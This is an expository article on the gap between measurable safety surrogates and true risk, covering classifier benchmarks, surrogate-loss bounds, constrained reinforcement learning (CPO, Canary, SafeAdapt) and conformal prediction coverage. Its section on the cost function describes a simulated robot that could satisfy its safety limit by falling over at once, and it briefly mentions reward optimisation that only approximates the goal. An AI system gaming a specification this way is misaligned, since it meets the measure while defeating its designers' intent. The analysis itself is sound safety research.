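# Reporting the known gap between a safety surrogate and the true risk

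## What a safety surrogate is and how it can differ from the true risk

A safety surrogate is a measurable quantity that the developers of an AI system optimise or test in place of the harm people care about. Developers need one because they cannot observe real-world harm during training, and often cannot afterwards either. So they count errors on a test set, add up a penalty signal, or check whether the system withstands a given kind of attack. The true risk is the probability and severity of real harm when people use the system. For some techniques, a formula or measurement gives a limit on how far the true risk may exceed the risk indicated by the surrogate. This limit is the mismatch term.

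To build a hate-speech filter, for example, a platform collects posts, pays people to mark each one as hateful or not, and tunes a classifier until it makes few mistakes on the marked posts. The error rate on those posts is the surrogate. The true risk is the harm from hateful posts that reach users and from legitimate posts that the platform removes. *HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) scored publicly available filters by average precision, which is high when a filter ranks hateful posts above all others. The filters averaged 87.2% on tests built around known difficulties, 40% on academic datasets, and 9.4% on a random sample of 240,000 tweets from a single day.

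Part of that fall occurs because hateful posts are rare, making up only about 0.7% of the sampled tweets. Suppose a filter catches 90% of hateful posts and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. On a test set that is half hateful, about 95% of its flags are correct. At 0.7%, only about 11% of the same filter's flags are correct. Anyone who knew the live share of hateful posts could have predicted this drop. The rest of the fall is harder to predict. For example, offensive but not hateful posts made up 32.3% of the 50 highest-scored posts on average.

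### Four sources of mismatch

A surrogate measured on a finite sample can differ from the true risk by chance. A filter that fails on 10 of 1,000 test posts has a measured failure rate of 1%, but a filter with a true rate of 1.7% would fail 10 times or fewer in about one in twenty such tests. *Bound to Disagree* (Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain, 2026) uses the exact form of this reasoning, which takes the highest failure rate at which so few failures would still be reasonably likely. Small samples leave wide margins. In *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026), a monitor for safety classifiers raised false alarms in 10 of 60 simulated runs, which is compatible with a true rate from 8.3% to 28.5%. Test questions are also a sample, and *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards institute NIST, separates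 accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions.

**Approximation during optimisation.** Training adjusts a model in small steps, but the number of mistakes doesn't change until an answer flips, so developers train on a smoother quantity instead. They also approximate when they compress a finished model to reduce the resources it needs, for instance by storing its internal numbers in 4 bits each. The gap caused by compression is easy to limit. When the original and compressed models give the same answer, both are right or both are wrong, so their error rates cannot differ by more than the share of cases on which they disagree. Developers can measure that share without labelled data. For 4-bit versions of two language models that classified product reviews, Bazinet and colleagues obtained an upper limit of about 2% on this gap.

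**Distribution shift**, a difference between the test data and the data a system processes in use, can make a good test result misleading. *Writerslogic at PAN 2026* (2026) reports a safety classifier that scored 0.834 in validation and 0.448 on shifted test data, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

**A surrogate can measure the wrong thing**, and more data does not fix this. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) describes an image filter that scored 84.6 on its own benchmark and 43.6 on another, and attributes the drop to the annotation style and policy assumptions in the filter's training data. Both benchmarks used the labels "safe" and "unsafe" but defined them differently. An error count also ignores severity, which is part of the true risk, so a missed insult counts as much as a missed threat of violence. Related failures occur when training optimizes hard for a reward that only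 approximates the goal, and when benchmarks miss the conditions of real use. Researchers at Princeton University describe the second problem for AI agents.

### How a 1% failure rate grows

Take the filter with 10 failures in 1,000 and add the sources one at a time.

| Source | Addition (percentage points) | Ceiling on the failure rate | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured rate | – | 1% | – |
| Finite samples | 0.7 | 1.7% | Computed |
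| Approximation: the platform ships a compressed copy | 2 | 3.7% | Computed |
| Distribution shift, at a distance of 0.05 | 5 | 8.7% | Assumed |
| Labels that miss the real harm | No figure | None | Unquantified |

The sampling allowance holds with 95% probability, and the compression allowance holds with 99% probability in the experiments it comes from. Both hold with at least 94% probability, so a developer could defend 3.7% as an upper bound, provided the test posts are independent draws from one source. *Regime-Conditional Verification* notes that its runs replay one composed stream of traffic, so the interval above describes reruns of that stream and not traffic in general.

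The 5 points for shift use the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. A failure is an event, so a distance of 0.05 can raise the failure rate by at most 5 points. This bound is valid, but using it requires a justified value for the distance. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, prove a looser inequality of the same kind, in which error in the new setting is at most error in the old one, plus twice the total variation distance between the inputs, plus the difference in how the two settings label the same input. They also point out that nobody can estimate this distance accurately from finite samples of arbitrary distributions.

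They propose a narrower distance that covers only the differences on which classifiers of a given type could err. Developers can estimate it from unlabelled data by training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. Using this distance adds a term to the bound, which is the combined error, in both settings, of the best single classifier of that type. In their example of a spam filter moved to a new user, this term is small if users broadly agree on what spam is. Checking that agreement requires labels from the new user, which the developer doesn't have.

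For the last row of the table, the true failure rate is at most the measured failure rate plus the share of cases in which the label and real harm disagree. Without a record of real harm, that share is unknown, so the bound can't be calculated.

### Four statuses, and bounds versus diagnostics

The labels in the table's last column show how much is known about each mismatch term's inputs. A term is *computed* when all its inputs are known, *estimated* when someone has measured them with error, *assumed* when someone takes them on trust, and *unquantified* when no number exists. A sum takes the label of its least certain part, so the 8.7% in the table is assumed even though two of its three additions are computed.

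Estimated terms are common wherever companies sample live use. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes a system that samples live content and has a language model label it. Sampling live content removes much of the problem of distribution shift, but the labeller still makes mistakes, and daily estimates still have wide intervals when violations are rare. Outsiders can read about the method, but the absolute levels remain confidential.

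A bound is a ceiling on the true risk, usually one that holds with a stated probability. It can be correct but useless. For an image classifier with a test error of 5.84%, Bazinet and colleagues obtained a bound of 17.36%. An older method gave 3.8 × 10²¹% for the same classifier. A bound like that, which rules out nothing of interest, is called vacuous.

A diagnostic can reveal a mismatch without bounding its size. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) trains a simple classifier to predict whether a prompt came from the training set or the evaluation set. On two halves of the same training data, it scores 0.503, where 0.5 is chance. A score well above that reveals a difference between the sets. The training and evaluation sets did differ. Kinds of harm that each made up less than 5% of the training prompts together accounted for 14.0% of the training prompts but 38.6% of the evaluation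 prompts.

A detected shift in the data may be harmless. In *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), which concerns models for tabular data, accuracy rose by 9.5 points when a classifier of census records moved from men's records to women's. The study therefore counts a shift as harmful only if accuracy falls by more than sampling noise could explain. With 1,280 cases, that threshold is about 4.8 points, so a real loss of 3 points would not count as harmful.

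The same measurement can be used in a bound or a diagnostic, and an error in it matters far more in the bound. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (Marchant, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) examines a bound on error under shift made up of the error on the original data, a sampling correction, and a term for the shift. To get the shift term, developers train a second model, the critic, to agree with the deployed model on the old data and disagree with it as much as possible on the new. They cannot maximise disagreement directly, so they use a smooth stand-in. The paper proves that, with more than two classes, the existing stand-ins can miss the maximum even with unlimited data. When the critic falls short of the maximum, the shift term is smaller, which lowers the bound, and the true error may exceed it.

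The replacement found a larger disagreement than the original in almost 80% of 130 comparisons. But with either version, the bound failed more often than its stated failure probability when that probability was small. The shift term is best treated as an estimate, even when it appears in a theorem. If the same search is used as a diagnostic, it only has to flag unusually high disagreement, and an underestimate means a missed alarm rather than a false guarantee.

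### The oldest exact case: classification losses

For one kind of approximation, an exact formula for the mismatch has been known since 2006. It applies to a classifier that gives each input $x$ a score $f(x)$ and answers yes or no according to the score's sign. If the correct answer $y$ is written as +1 or −1, the product $yf(x)$, called the margin, is positive when the classifier is right. The error rate $R(f)$ is the fraction of cases the classifier gets wrong. Finding the classifier with the fewest errors is computationally intractable for many types of classifier, so training minimises $R_\phi(f)$, the average of a smoother function $\phi$ of the margin. The lowest values of $R$ and $R_\phi$ that any classifier could reach are written $R^*$ and $R_\phi^*$.

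Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006), in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds*, proved that

$$\psi\big(R(f)-R^*\big)\;\le\;R_\phi(f)-R_\phi^*.$$

Applying a function $\psi$ to the classifier's excess error over the best possible gives a value no greater than its excess surrogate loss. The function $\psi$ depends only on the chosen loss and is derived from the minimum extra loss a classifier must incur to give the less likely answer. If that minimum is close to zero, a low loss is poor evidence of few errors.

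Three common losses show how much the choice of loss matters. For the hinge loss, $\max(1-\alpha,0)$ at margin $\alpha$, $\psi(\theta)=\theta$, so an excess loss of 0.01 allows at most 1 percentage point of excess error. For the squared hinge loss, $\psi(\theta)=\theta^2$, and the same excess loss allows up to 10 points. For the exponential loss, $e^{-\alpha}$, $\psi(\theta)=1-\sqrt{1-\theta^2}$, and the limit is about 14 points. These bounds cannot be improved, because for each $\psi$ there are data on which the inequality comes arbitrarily close to equality.

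Some plausible losses give no guarantee about the true risk. A convex loss yields a useful inequality exactly when it has a well-defined, negative slope at zero. Bartlett and colleagues construct a loss that falls steadily as the margin grows but has a kink at zero, and a classifier can minimize that loss and still give the wrong answer.

The function $\psi$ is computed in the strict sense, but the inequality as a whole rarely is, because nobody knows $R_\phi^*$ on real data and the excess loss of 0.01 has to be estimated or assumed. The inequality also limits only how much more often the classifier errs than the best possible one, which may itself fail often where labels are noisy. For ordinary errors, a developer can avoid these problems by testing the finished classifier on fresh labelled data.

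Counting errors directly is much harder with adversarial errors, where a case counts as a failure if *any* change to the input up to a size $\epsilon$ would flip the answer. An exact count would mean searching every possible change, so a link between the surrogate and the true error matters more. The link is also weaker, because no convex loss guarantees for all data that minimising the surrogate also minimises the true error. In a known counterexample, both classes are spread evenly over the same ball of radius $\epsilon$, and the score is slightly positive everywhere except at the centre, where it is slightly negative. As the scores shrink towards zero, the surrogate loss approaches its minimum. Yet an attacker can move any point to the centre or away from it, so every case counts as an error, while a classifier that always gave the same answer would fail on only half.

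*Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (Frank, 2025) gives bounds on excess adversarial error in terms of excess adversarial surrogate loss for cases where the two are linked. The main bound applies when the likelier class always has a probability of at least $1/2 + a$ for some margin $a$, even under the best possible attack. Excess error is then at most a constant times excess surrogate loss. For the hinge loss with $a = 1/4$, the constant is about 5.2, so an excess loss of 0.01 allows about 5 percentage points of excess error, compared with 1 point if the constant were 1. The constant grows without limit as $a$ shrinks to zero. Another bound, which depends on the data in a more complicated way, covers some cases where no such margin exists.

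The weakness is $a$, which describes data under an optimal attack that developers do not observe. Frank leaves open which properties of ordinary data would guarantee $a$ and whether the bounds are the best possible. The mismatch term for adversarial errors is therefore assumed, except in constructed examples.

### Vocabulary for systems that act and for prediction sets

Calibration data are labelled examples that developers hold back from training and use to set a threshold, such as the score above which a filter blocks a post. They are kept separate because a threshold set on examples the model was trained on will look better than it is. *Regime-Conditional Verification* splits its data into sets for training, calibration and simulated traffic, and a script checks that no example is in more than one set. The paper also warns that some of its results for the classifier WildGuard rest partly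 on WildGuard's own training data.

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error. Its policy is the rule by which it chooses its next action in each situation. Training adjusts the policy to make one number, the reward, as large as possible while keeping a separate number, the cost, below a limit. The cost might track collisions or forbidden outputs, for example. A discount factor between 0 and 1 gives less weight to rewards and costs further in the future. At 0.99, a collision 100 steps away counts for about 37% of an immediate one, and the total discounted cost can never exceed 100 times the largest cost of a single step.

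## Proofs in constrained reinforcement learning: how far a safety limit can be exceeded

Reinforcement learning with a cost limit has a standard mathematical model, the constrained Markov decision process. It has states, actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, a reward and a cost for every step, and a limit $d$. If $J(\pi)$ is the expected discounted total reward of a policy $\pi$, and $J_C(\pi)$ its expected discounted total cost, the task is

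$$\max_\pi J(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi)\le d.$$

In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots this way. In one task, a robot earns reward for running in a wide circle, and each step outside a central strip counts as one violation. A limit lets the developer state directly how many violations are acceptable. The alternative is to subtract a fixed penalty from the reward for each violation, but the right penalty is hard to guess. With a four-legged robot, a penalty of 1 led to a huge number of violations, and with a penalty of 5 the robot never learned to earn any reward.

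### Estimating a new policy's cost from old data

Training proceeds in rounds. The developer runs the current policy, records what happens, and uses the records to choose a slightly different policy. To respect the limit, the developer needs to know whether the new policy will stay within it before running it. The records cover only the states that the old policy reached, and a robot that turns a little earlier may reach different ones. The developer could find out by running every candidate, but that would require fresh data each time and could cause the violations the limit is meant to prevent.

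Constrained Policy Optimization, or CPO, starts from the old policy's cost and adds a correction for the changed actions. The correction uses the cost advantage $A_C(s,a)$, which is the extra cost to expect from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then returning to the old policy, compared with following the old policy throughout. An exact identity links the costs of an old policy $\pi$ and a new policy $\pi'$:

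$$J_C(\pi')=J_C(\pi)+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho_{\pi'},\;a\sim\pi'}\big[A_C(s,a)\big].$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $\rho_{\pi'}$ is the distribution of states that the new policy visits, with later visits discounted. The developer has no sample from $\rho_{\pi'}$, so CPO substitutes $\rho_\pi$, the distribution for the old policy, which gives the surrogate cost. In each round, CPO looks for the policy with the highest estimated reward among those whose surrogate cost is at most $d$ and whose behaviour stays close to the old policy's.

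### Deriving the bound

The mismatch term limits the damage from that one substitution. Achiam and colleagues derive it as follows.

1. The surrogate averages the right quantity over the wrong states. The resulting error is at most the largest absolute value of that quantity, multiplied by the total difference between the two state distributions. The largest value is $\varepsilon=\max_s|\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi'}[A_C(s,a)]|$, so the error is at most $\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}\lVert\rho_{\pi'}-\rho_\pi\rVert_1$.
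2. Policies that act alike visit similar states. The difference $\lVert\rho_{\pi'}-\rho_\pi\rVert_1$ is at most $\frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}$ times the total variation distance between the two policies' action choices, averaged over the states the old policy visits. The factor $\frac{1}{1-\gamma}$ appears because one different action can change every state that follows.
3. CPO controls closeness through the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of how much two distributions differ, and keeps its average at or below a chosen number $\delta$. By a standard inequality, the average total variation distance is then at most $\sqrt{\delta/2}$.
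4. Multiplying these factors gives the largest possible error. Since the surrogate cost is at most $d$,

$$J_C(\pi')\;\le\;d+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The developer chooses $d$, $\delta$ and $\gamma$, but $\varepsilon$ is unknown. It is a maximum over all states, including those that no run has reached, and it depends on true advantages, for which the developer has only a neural network's estimates. If no step has a cost above 1, no advantage can exceed $1/(1-\gamma)$, and substituting this crude upper bound for $\varepsilon$ lets the developer compute the whole term. The table shows both versions of the term for $\delta=0.01$.

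| Discount factor | Largest possible total cost | Excess over the limit if ε = 1 (assumed) | Excess with the largest possible ε (computed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 12.7 | 127 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 1,400 | 140,000 |
| 0.995 | 200 | 5,629 | 1.1 million |

The bound in every row is vacuous, because the excess it permits is larger than any cost the system could incur. The last row uses the settings of the original experiments, where $\gamma$ was 0.995, $\delta$ was 0.01, and the limits ranged from 0.1 to 10. *Reinforcement Learning in a Safety-Embedded MDP with Trajectory Optimization* (2023) used a limit of 0, but reports that later work on Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks, commonly used 25.

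Measured violations are far smaller. On a task where a robot must reach a goal while avoiding hazards, *KFCPO* (2025) reports that CPO exceeded the limit with an average cost of 28.05, while a competing method stayed within it at 21.46. The limit was therefore between these two figures, so CPO exceeded it by less than 7.

### Why a vacuous bound can still guide an algorithm

The permitted excess shrinks with $\delta$ and disappears when the policy doesn't change. At the current policy, the surrogate cost and the true cost have the same value and the same slope, so a small enough step that clearly lowers one also lowers the other. Under the bound, halving the permitted excess requires cutting $\delta$ to a quarter of its value. The quantity to limit is the average change in behaviour over the states visited. Earlier bounds of this kind used the largest change in any state, which cannot be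 determined from samples.

A developer could enforce the bound directly. Achiam and colleagues first describe an update that keeps the surrogate cost plus a mismatch term below $d$. With a large enough coefficient on that term, no update would break the limit. They set this version aside because it allows only tiny steps when $\gamma$ is close to 1. With $\gamma=0.995$ and $\varepsilon=1$, for example, cutting the permitted excess to 10 would mean reducing $\delta$ from 0.01 to about 0.00000003. CPO gives up the strict guarantee so that training can finish in a reasonable time.

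So the theorem justifies the algorithm's design, but evidence that it respects its limit has to come from experiments. A developer who reported the theorem as a safety guarantee would be reporting a bound that every possible behaviour satisfies.

### What the running program no longer guarantees

The bound applies to a policy that truly satisfies the surrogate limit. For networks with thousands of parameters, CPO solves for such a policy only approximately. It uses linear approximations of the reward and cost and a quadratic approximation of the divergence, all estimated from samples. It then shortens the step until the *estimated* surrogate cost falls below the limit. Sometimes, usually after an earlier bad step, no permitted step would bring the cost below the limit, and CPO makes an update that only reduces cost. The bound doesn't cover these recovery updates. *First Order Optimization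 in Policy Space for Constrained Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports that CPO's approximations often lead to updates that require such recovery.

Achiam and colleagues expected such errors and built in a margin. In most tasks, they limited the real cost plus a learned prediction of the chance of entering an unsafe state soon. This margin offset almost all of the approximation error. In the two simplest tasks, CPO held the cost it was limiting almost exactly at the limit.

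The results didn't carry over well to harder tasks. Two years later, *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei) introduced Safety Gym and found that CPO performed poorly there compared with Lagrangian methods, which raise a penalty on cost while the policy is over the limit and lower it when the policy is under. Unlike CPO, these methods have no theorem bounding violations during training. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists no theoretical safety guarantee for CPO, either during training or after it.

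The problem may arise partly because the theorem and the benchmarks measure different costs. Safety benchmarks usually add up undiscounted cost over an episode of fixed length, whereas CPO estimates a discounted cost over an endless run. At $\gamma=0.99$, a violation 500 steps into an episode counts for less than 1% of an immediate one, so a policy can look safe by CPO's estimate while it accumulates violations late in each episode. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Finite-Horizon Gradient-based Estimation*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested CPO's kind of estimate on a deliberately simple task with an undiscounted limit. The error in the predicted change in cost was sometimes larger than the change itself. Their alternative method estimates the undiscounted cost directly, but it needs a differentiable simulator or a differentiable learned model of the environment.

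Errors in learned cost estimates remain a problem in recent work. *SGPC* (Liu, Zhang and Cong, 2026) corrects its estimates by subtracting the average gap between predicted and observed cost. The paper calls this a heuristic, because the two averages come from different states and cover different lengths of time. Subtracting the same number everywhere also leaves the estimate too high in some states and too low in others, where the policy may then take a high-cost action.

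### Average cost and rare disasters

Suppose all of these estimates were perfect, and a policy kept its average cost at exactly 25 in episodes of 1,000 steps. It would meet the limit whether it spent 25 steps of every episode in a hazardous area or avoided the area in 39 episodes out of 40 and spent the whole of the other episode there. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) criticises the usual cost measure for treating rare severe events like frequent mild ones, and proposes counting consecutive unsafe steps.

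A limit on the average cost also loosely limits how often episodes can have very high costs. If costs are never negative and average 25, at most one episode in ten can have a cost of 250 or more. But Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023) point out in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* that an average limit permits some violation in every episode. They consider this unsuitable for applications such as self-driving cars, where even one collision is unacceptable. They prefer to constrain the probability of entering an unsafe state at any point in an episode, keeping it below a set level.

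A developer can turn a limit on the average number of unsafe steps into a probability guarantee by making the limit much stricter. The chance of at least one unsafe step can't exceed the expected number of unsafe steps, so keeping the expected number below 0.02 per episode keeps the chance below 2%. That is 1,250 times stricter than a limit of 25, and it reduces performance. If a typical violation lasts 50 steps, the stricter limit allows one violation in every 2,500 episodes, although the developer would have accepted one in 50. Chen and colleagues prove that the best policy under the probability constraint earns at least as much reward as the best policy under the stricter average limit, and they bound the difference. The bound is larger where the limit is harder to meet.

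When the limit is zero, the distinction disappears, because a cost that is never negative can average zero only if violations essentially never happen. For this reason, *SB-TRPO* (2025) sets the limit to zero for all the methods it compares. The CPO bound doesn't guarantee zero cost even then, because its mismatch term doesn't shrink with $d$.

### Tail-risk constraints and the Cantelli variant

Constraints on the tail of the cost distribution fall between constraints on the average cost and constraints that allow zero violations. A value-at-risk constraint allows the total cost to exceed a limit $\ell$ in at most, say, 2% of episodes. A conditional value-at-risk constraint is stricter and requires the *average* cost of the worst 2% of episodes to stay below $\ell$. Both are hard to estimate because each batch contains only a few episodes from the tail. In a batch of 100 episodes, a 2% event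 occurs about twice.

Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, avoid this difficulty by using every episode. Their method, Canary, relies on Cantelli's inequality. If the total cost $C$ has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and $\mu$ is below $\ell$, then

$$P(C\ge\ell)\;\le\;\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+(\ell-\mu)^2}.$$

The right-hand side is at most 2% only if the mean lies at least seven standard deviations below the limit. If costs followed a bell curve, about two standard deviations would be enough. Cantelli's inequality holds for every distribution with that mean and standard deviation, and no bound that uses only those two numbers can be tighter.

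The experiments support this caution. Tangri and Calliess trained each method 30 times on three tasks, with a target of at most 2% of episodes over the limit. In EcoAnt, a four-legged robot must run on a limited battery; in PointGoal, a robot must avoid hazards on its way to a goal; and in IcyLake, a player crosses a small grid. The methods included a version of CPO that constrains the share of episodes over the limit, and CVaR-CPO, which constrains conditional value at risk. The table gives the share of episodes over the limit in the second half of training, with the reward in brackets.

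| Task | Canary | CPO | CVaR-CPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| EcoAnt | 0.2% (81) | 3.0% (203) | 3.8% (123) |
| PointGoal | 1.1% (4.0) | 6.0% (12.1) | 1.5% (6.4) |
| IcyLake | 1.6% (0.67) | 4.1% (0.96) | 2.0% (0.93) |

Canary met the target on average in all three tasks, and in 82 of its 90 individual runs, but it earned the least reward of the three methods in every task. In EcoAnt, its violation rate was a tenth of what the target allowed, but it earned less than half as much reward as CPO.

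In EcoAnt and PointGoal, however, the trained policies did not satisfy Canary's own constraint. Their mean costs were typically 6.1 and 5.0 standard deviations below the limit, short of the required seven. Cantelli's inequality then caps the violation rates at about 2.6% and 3.8%, both above the target. The policies met the target because the real cost distributions were less extreme than the worst case the inequality allows. Violations were still far more frequent than a bell curve would predict, which is around one in a billion for EcoAnt and one in ten million for PointGoal. A developer who assumed a bell curve would have understated the risk in EcoAnt by a factor of about two million.

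Tangri and Calliess also extend the CPO theorem to their constraint, but the extension has the same weaknesses as the original. It contains the factor $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ and maxima over all states, and it leaves out estimation error. Their experiments use undiscounted costs, so $\gamma=1$ and the permitted excess is infinite. The measured violation rates are therefore the only safety evidence for these policies. They are good evidence for these three simulated tasks, because a simulator can generate as many new episodes as are needed to estimate the rates.

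### SafeAdapt: a certificate with a threshold

A developer can avoid predicting future cost by listing the forbidden actions. *SAFEADAPT* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) applies this approach to a common problem, where a system that behaves safely on one task stops doing so when developers retrain it for another. The method needs a rule that marks each action in each state as unsafe if it has any chance of leading to an unsafe state in the next step, and as safe otherwise. A policy counts as safe if its most probable action is safe in every state where an unsafe action exists.

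That test is exact but, like an error count, changes too abruptly to train on. The smoother surrogate is the total probability that the policy gives to safe actions. If a state has $M$ safe actions, a total above $M/(1+M)$ proves that the policy is safe there. At least one safe action then has a probability above $1/(1+M)$, and the unsafe actions together have less than that, so the most probable action is safe.

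Below the threshold, a higher surrogate can go with a less safe policy. Take a state with two safe actions and one unsafe action, where the threshold is 2/3:

| | Safe action 1 | Safe action 2 | Unsafe action | Surrogate | Most probable action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.60 | Safe |
| After | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.61 | Unsafe |

The surrogate rises because the second safe action gains more probability than the first one loses. But because the two safe actions split the probability, the unsafe action is the most probable single action. A developer who tracked only the surrogate would record an improvement. SafeAdapt avoids this by enforcing the threshold. Before retraining, it calculates a range for each network parameter so that every policy within those ranges stays above the threshold in every relevant state. After each training step, it moves any parameter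 that has left its range back to the edge.

In Frozen Lake, a grid with holes in the ice, Anisimov and colleagues trained a policy on one layout and retrained it on a second. Ordinary retraining left the policy safe in 88% of the relevant states of the first layout, and only 10% of its runs there avoided the holes. With SafeAdapt, both figures stayed at 100%. Both methods solved the second layout every time. On larger grids, SafeAdapt stayed fully safe on the first layout but did slightly worse on the second.

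SafeAdapt computes the mismatch term for the property it certifies, and the term is zero. It can do this because the worlds are small enough for a program to check every state. The certificate covers only the old task, not hazards in the new one. It also assumes that the system always takes its most probable action. When two actions are safe, a certified policy may still give almost a third of its probability to unsafe ones, so a system that sampled its actions from those probabilities could often act unsafely.

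### The cost function itself

All of these proofs assume that the cost function, or the list of unsafe actions, accounts for harm correctly. One of the original CPO tasks includes a harm that the cost function omits. A four-legged robot collects apples and has to avoid bombs, and each bomb it touches adds 1 to the cost. Falling over adds nothing to the cost, because the designers penalised it through the reward instead. A fall also ends the episode, so a robot that falls over immediately touches no bombs and satisfies the safety limit. Only the reward penalty discourages this policy, and the bound on cost would be just as valid for it.

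Ray and colleagues address the objection that constraints don't solve the specification problem, because someone still has to specify the cost correctly. They reply that developers can learn cost functions from human judgements, as they already do with rewards. They also conjecture that a separate cost function is easier to reuse, since a rule against hitting people applies whatever a robot is building. Neither point bounds the error in a learned cost, which would require a separate result on mis-specified rewards or costs. Without such a result, a policy's measured cost can be zero even if a harm that the cost function omits occurs in every episode.

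## Proofs in conformal prediction: how much a promised success rate can fall

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers instead of a single one, and the developer chooses how often that set must contain the correct answer. It limits errors for any model, however poor, and needs only a modest number of labelled cases for calibration. The guarantee holds when new cases resemble the calibration cases in a precise sense. When they don't, a theorem from 2022 limits how far the success rate can fall.

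### Split conformal prediction on 19 posts

Suppose a classifier sorts posts into four categories: harmless, insult, threat and incitement. For each post, a platform wants a set of categories that contains the right one at least 90% of the time, so the tolerated miss rate $\alpha$ is 10%. The platform has 19 labelled posts that were not used in training. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) describes the usual procedure for building such sets, split conformal prediction.

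1. Score each calibration post by how badly the classifier did on it. Here the score is 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the correct category.
2. Sort the scores and take the one at position $(1-\alpha)(n+1)$, rounded up, where $n$ is the number of calibration cases. With 19 posts, $0.9\times 20=18$, so the threshold is the 18th smallest score. Suppose it is 0.80.
3. For a new post, include every category whose score would be at most 0.80, which means every category with a probability of at least 0.20. If the classifier gives 0.55 to harmless, 0.30 to insult, 0.10 to threat and 0.05 to incitement, the set is {harmless, insult}.

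To prove the guarantee, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, add the new case to the calibration cases and call a case "strange" if its score is among the largest. In this example, the two highest-scoring posts of the 20 are strange, and the set misses the correct category only if the new post is one of them. If the new post is equally likely to hold any place in the ranking, the probability of a miss is at most 2 in 20, or 10%. The argument does not depend on the classifier's quality. A bad classifier produces high scores, which raise the threshold and enlarge the sets. In the extreme, the set contains all four categories, so it always includes the correct one but is useless.

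The 10% is an average over calibration samples as well as over new posts, but a platform has only one calibration sample. With 19 calibration posts, about one in twelve thresholds would miss more than 20% of new posts. With 1,000, the miss rate would usually be within 2 percentage points of 10%.

### Why the order of the data must carry no information

The new post is as likely as any other to be strange only if the data are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the same cases is equally likely. Independent draws from one source are exchangeable. So are cards dealt from a shuffled pack, even though each card changes the odds for the next.

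Exchangeability fails when the order of the cases carries information. If users invent coded insults that the classifier misreads, a post from this week is more likely to be strange than one from last year, and the miss rate rises above 10%. Drift can also make cases easier, which leaves the prediction sets larger than necessary. In an experiment by Barber and colleagues on Australian electricity data, prediction intervals with a 90% target covered 85.2% of outcomes.

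### The coverage-gap bound

Their method lets the developer trust some calibration cases more than others. Before looking at the data, the developer gives each case $i$ a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1, and the new case always has weight 1. The threshold is then a weighted quantile, the lowest score at or below which the calibration cases hold a share $1-\alpha$ of the total weight. Equal weights of 1 give back the ordinary method. For data with any distribution and any kind of dependence,

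$$P\big(Y_{n+1}\in C(X_{n+1})\big)\;\ge\;1-\alpha-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\tilde w_i\,d_{\mathrm{TV}}(Z,Z^i).$$

- $X_{n+1}$ is the new case's input, $Y_{n+1}$ its correct answer and $C(X_{n+1})$ the prediction set, so the left-hand side is the actual success rate, or coverage.
- $1-\alpha$ is the promised rate.
- $\tilde w_i=w_i/(1+w_1+\dots+w_n)$ is case $i$'s share of the total weight.
- $Z$ is the whole sequence of calibration cases followed by the new case, and $Z^i$ is the same sequence with case $i$ and the new case swapped.
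- $d_{\mathrm{TV}}$ is the total variation distance.

The sum, called the mismatch term, is an upper bound on the coverage gap, which is how far actual coverage falls below the promised level. If the data are exchangeable, a swap does not change their distribution, so the sum is zero.

The sum comes from swapping the new case into a position picked at random, with probability equal to that position's share of the weight. Strange cases can hold at most a share $\alpha$ of the weight, so if swaps made no difference, the new case would be strange with probability at most $\alpha$. Swapping with case $i$ can change the probability of any event by at most $d_{\mathrm{TV}}(Z,Z^i)$, and averaging these distances by weight gives the sum.

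The bound depends on single swaps, so it can be small even when the data as a whole are far from exchangeable. Suppose labels are positive with a probability of 51% for even-numbered cases and 49% for odd-numbered ones. The alternation is easy to detect in a long record, but swapping any two cases changes very little, so the bound limits the loss of coverage to 4 percentage points.

### A worked example with old and recent data

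When cases are independent, swapping case $i$ with the new case changes the distribution at only two positions. If the distributions of the two cases are at distance $\delta$, then $d_{\mathrm{TV}}(Z,Z^i)$ is at most $2\delta-\delta^2$. For example, a platform might have 1,000 independent calibration posts, with 500 recent ones that have today's distribution and 500 from an older period at a distance of 0.1 from today. The recent posts add nothing to the sum, and each old post adds up to 0.19 times its share of the weight.

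With equal weights, the sum is $500\times 0.19/1001$, or about 9.5 points, so promised coverage of 90% could fall to 80.5%. If the platform gives each old post a weight of 0.1, the total weight is $500+50+1=551$. The sum drops to $50\times 0.19/551$, or about 1.7 points, so coverage is at least 88.3%.

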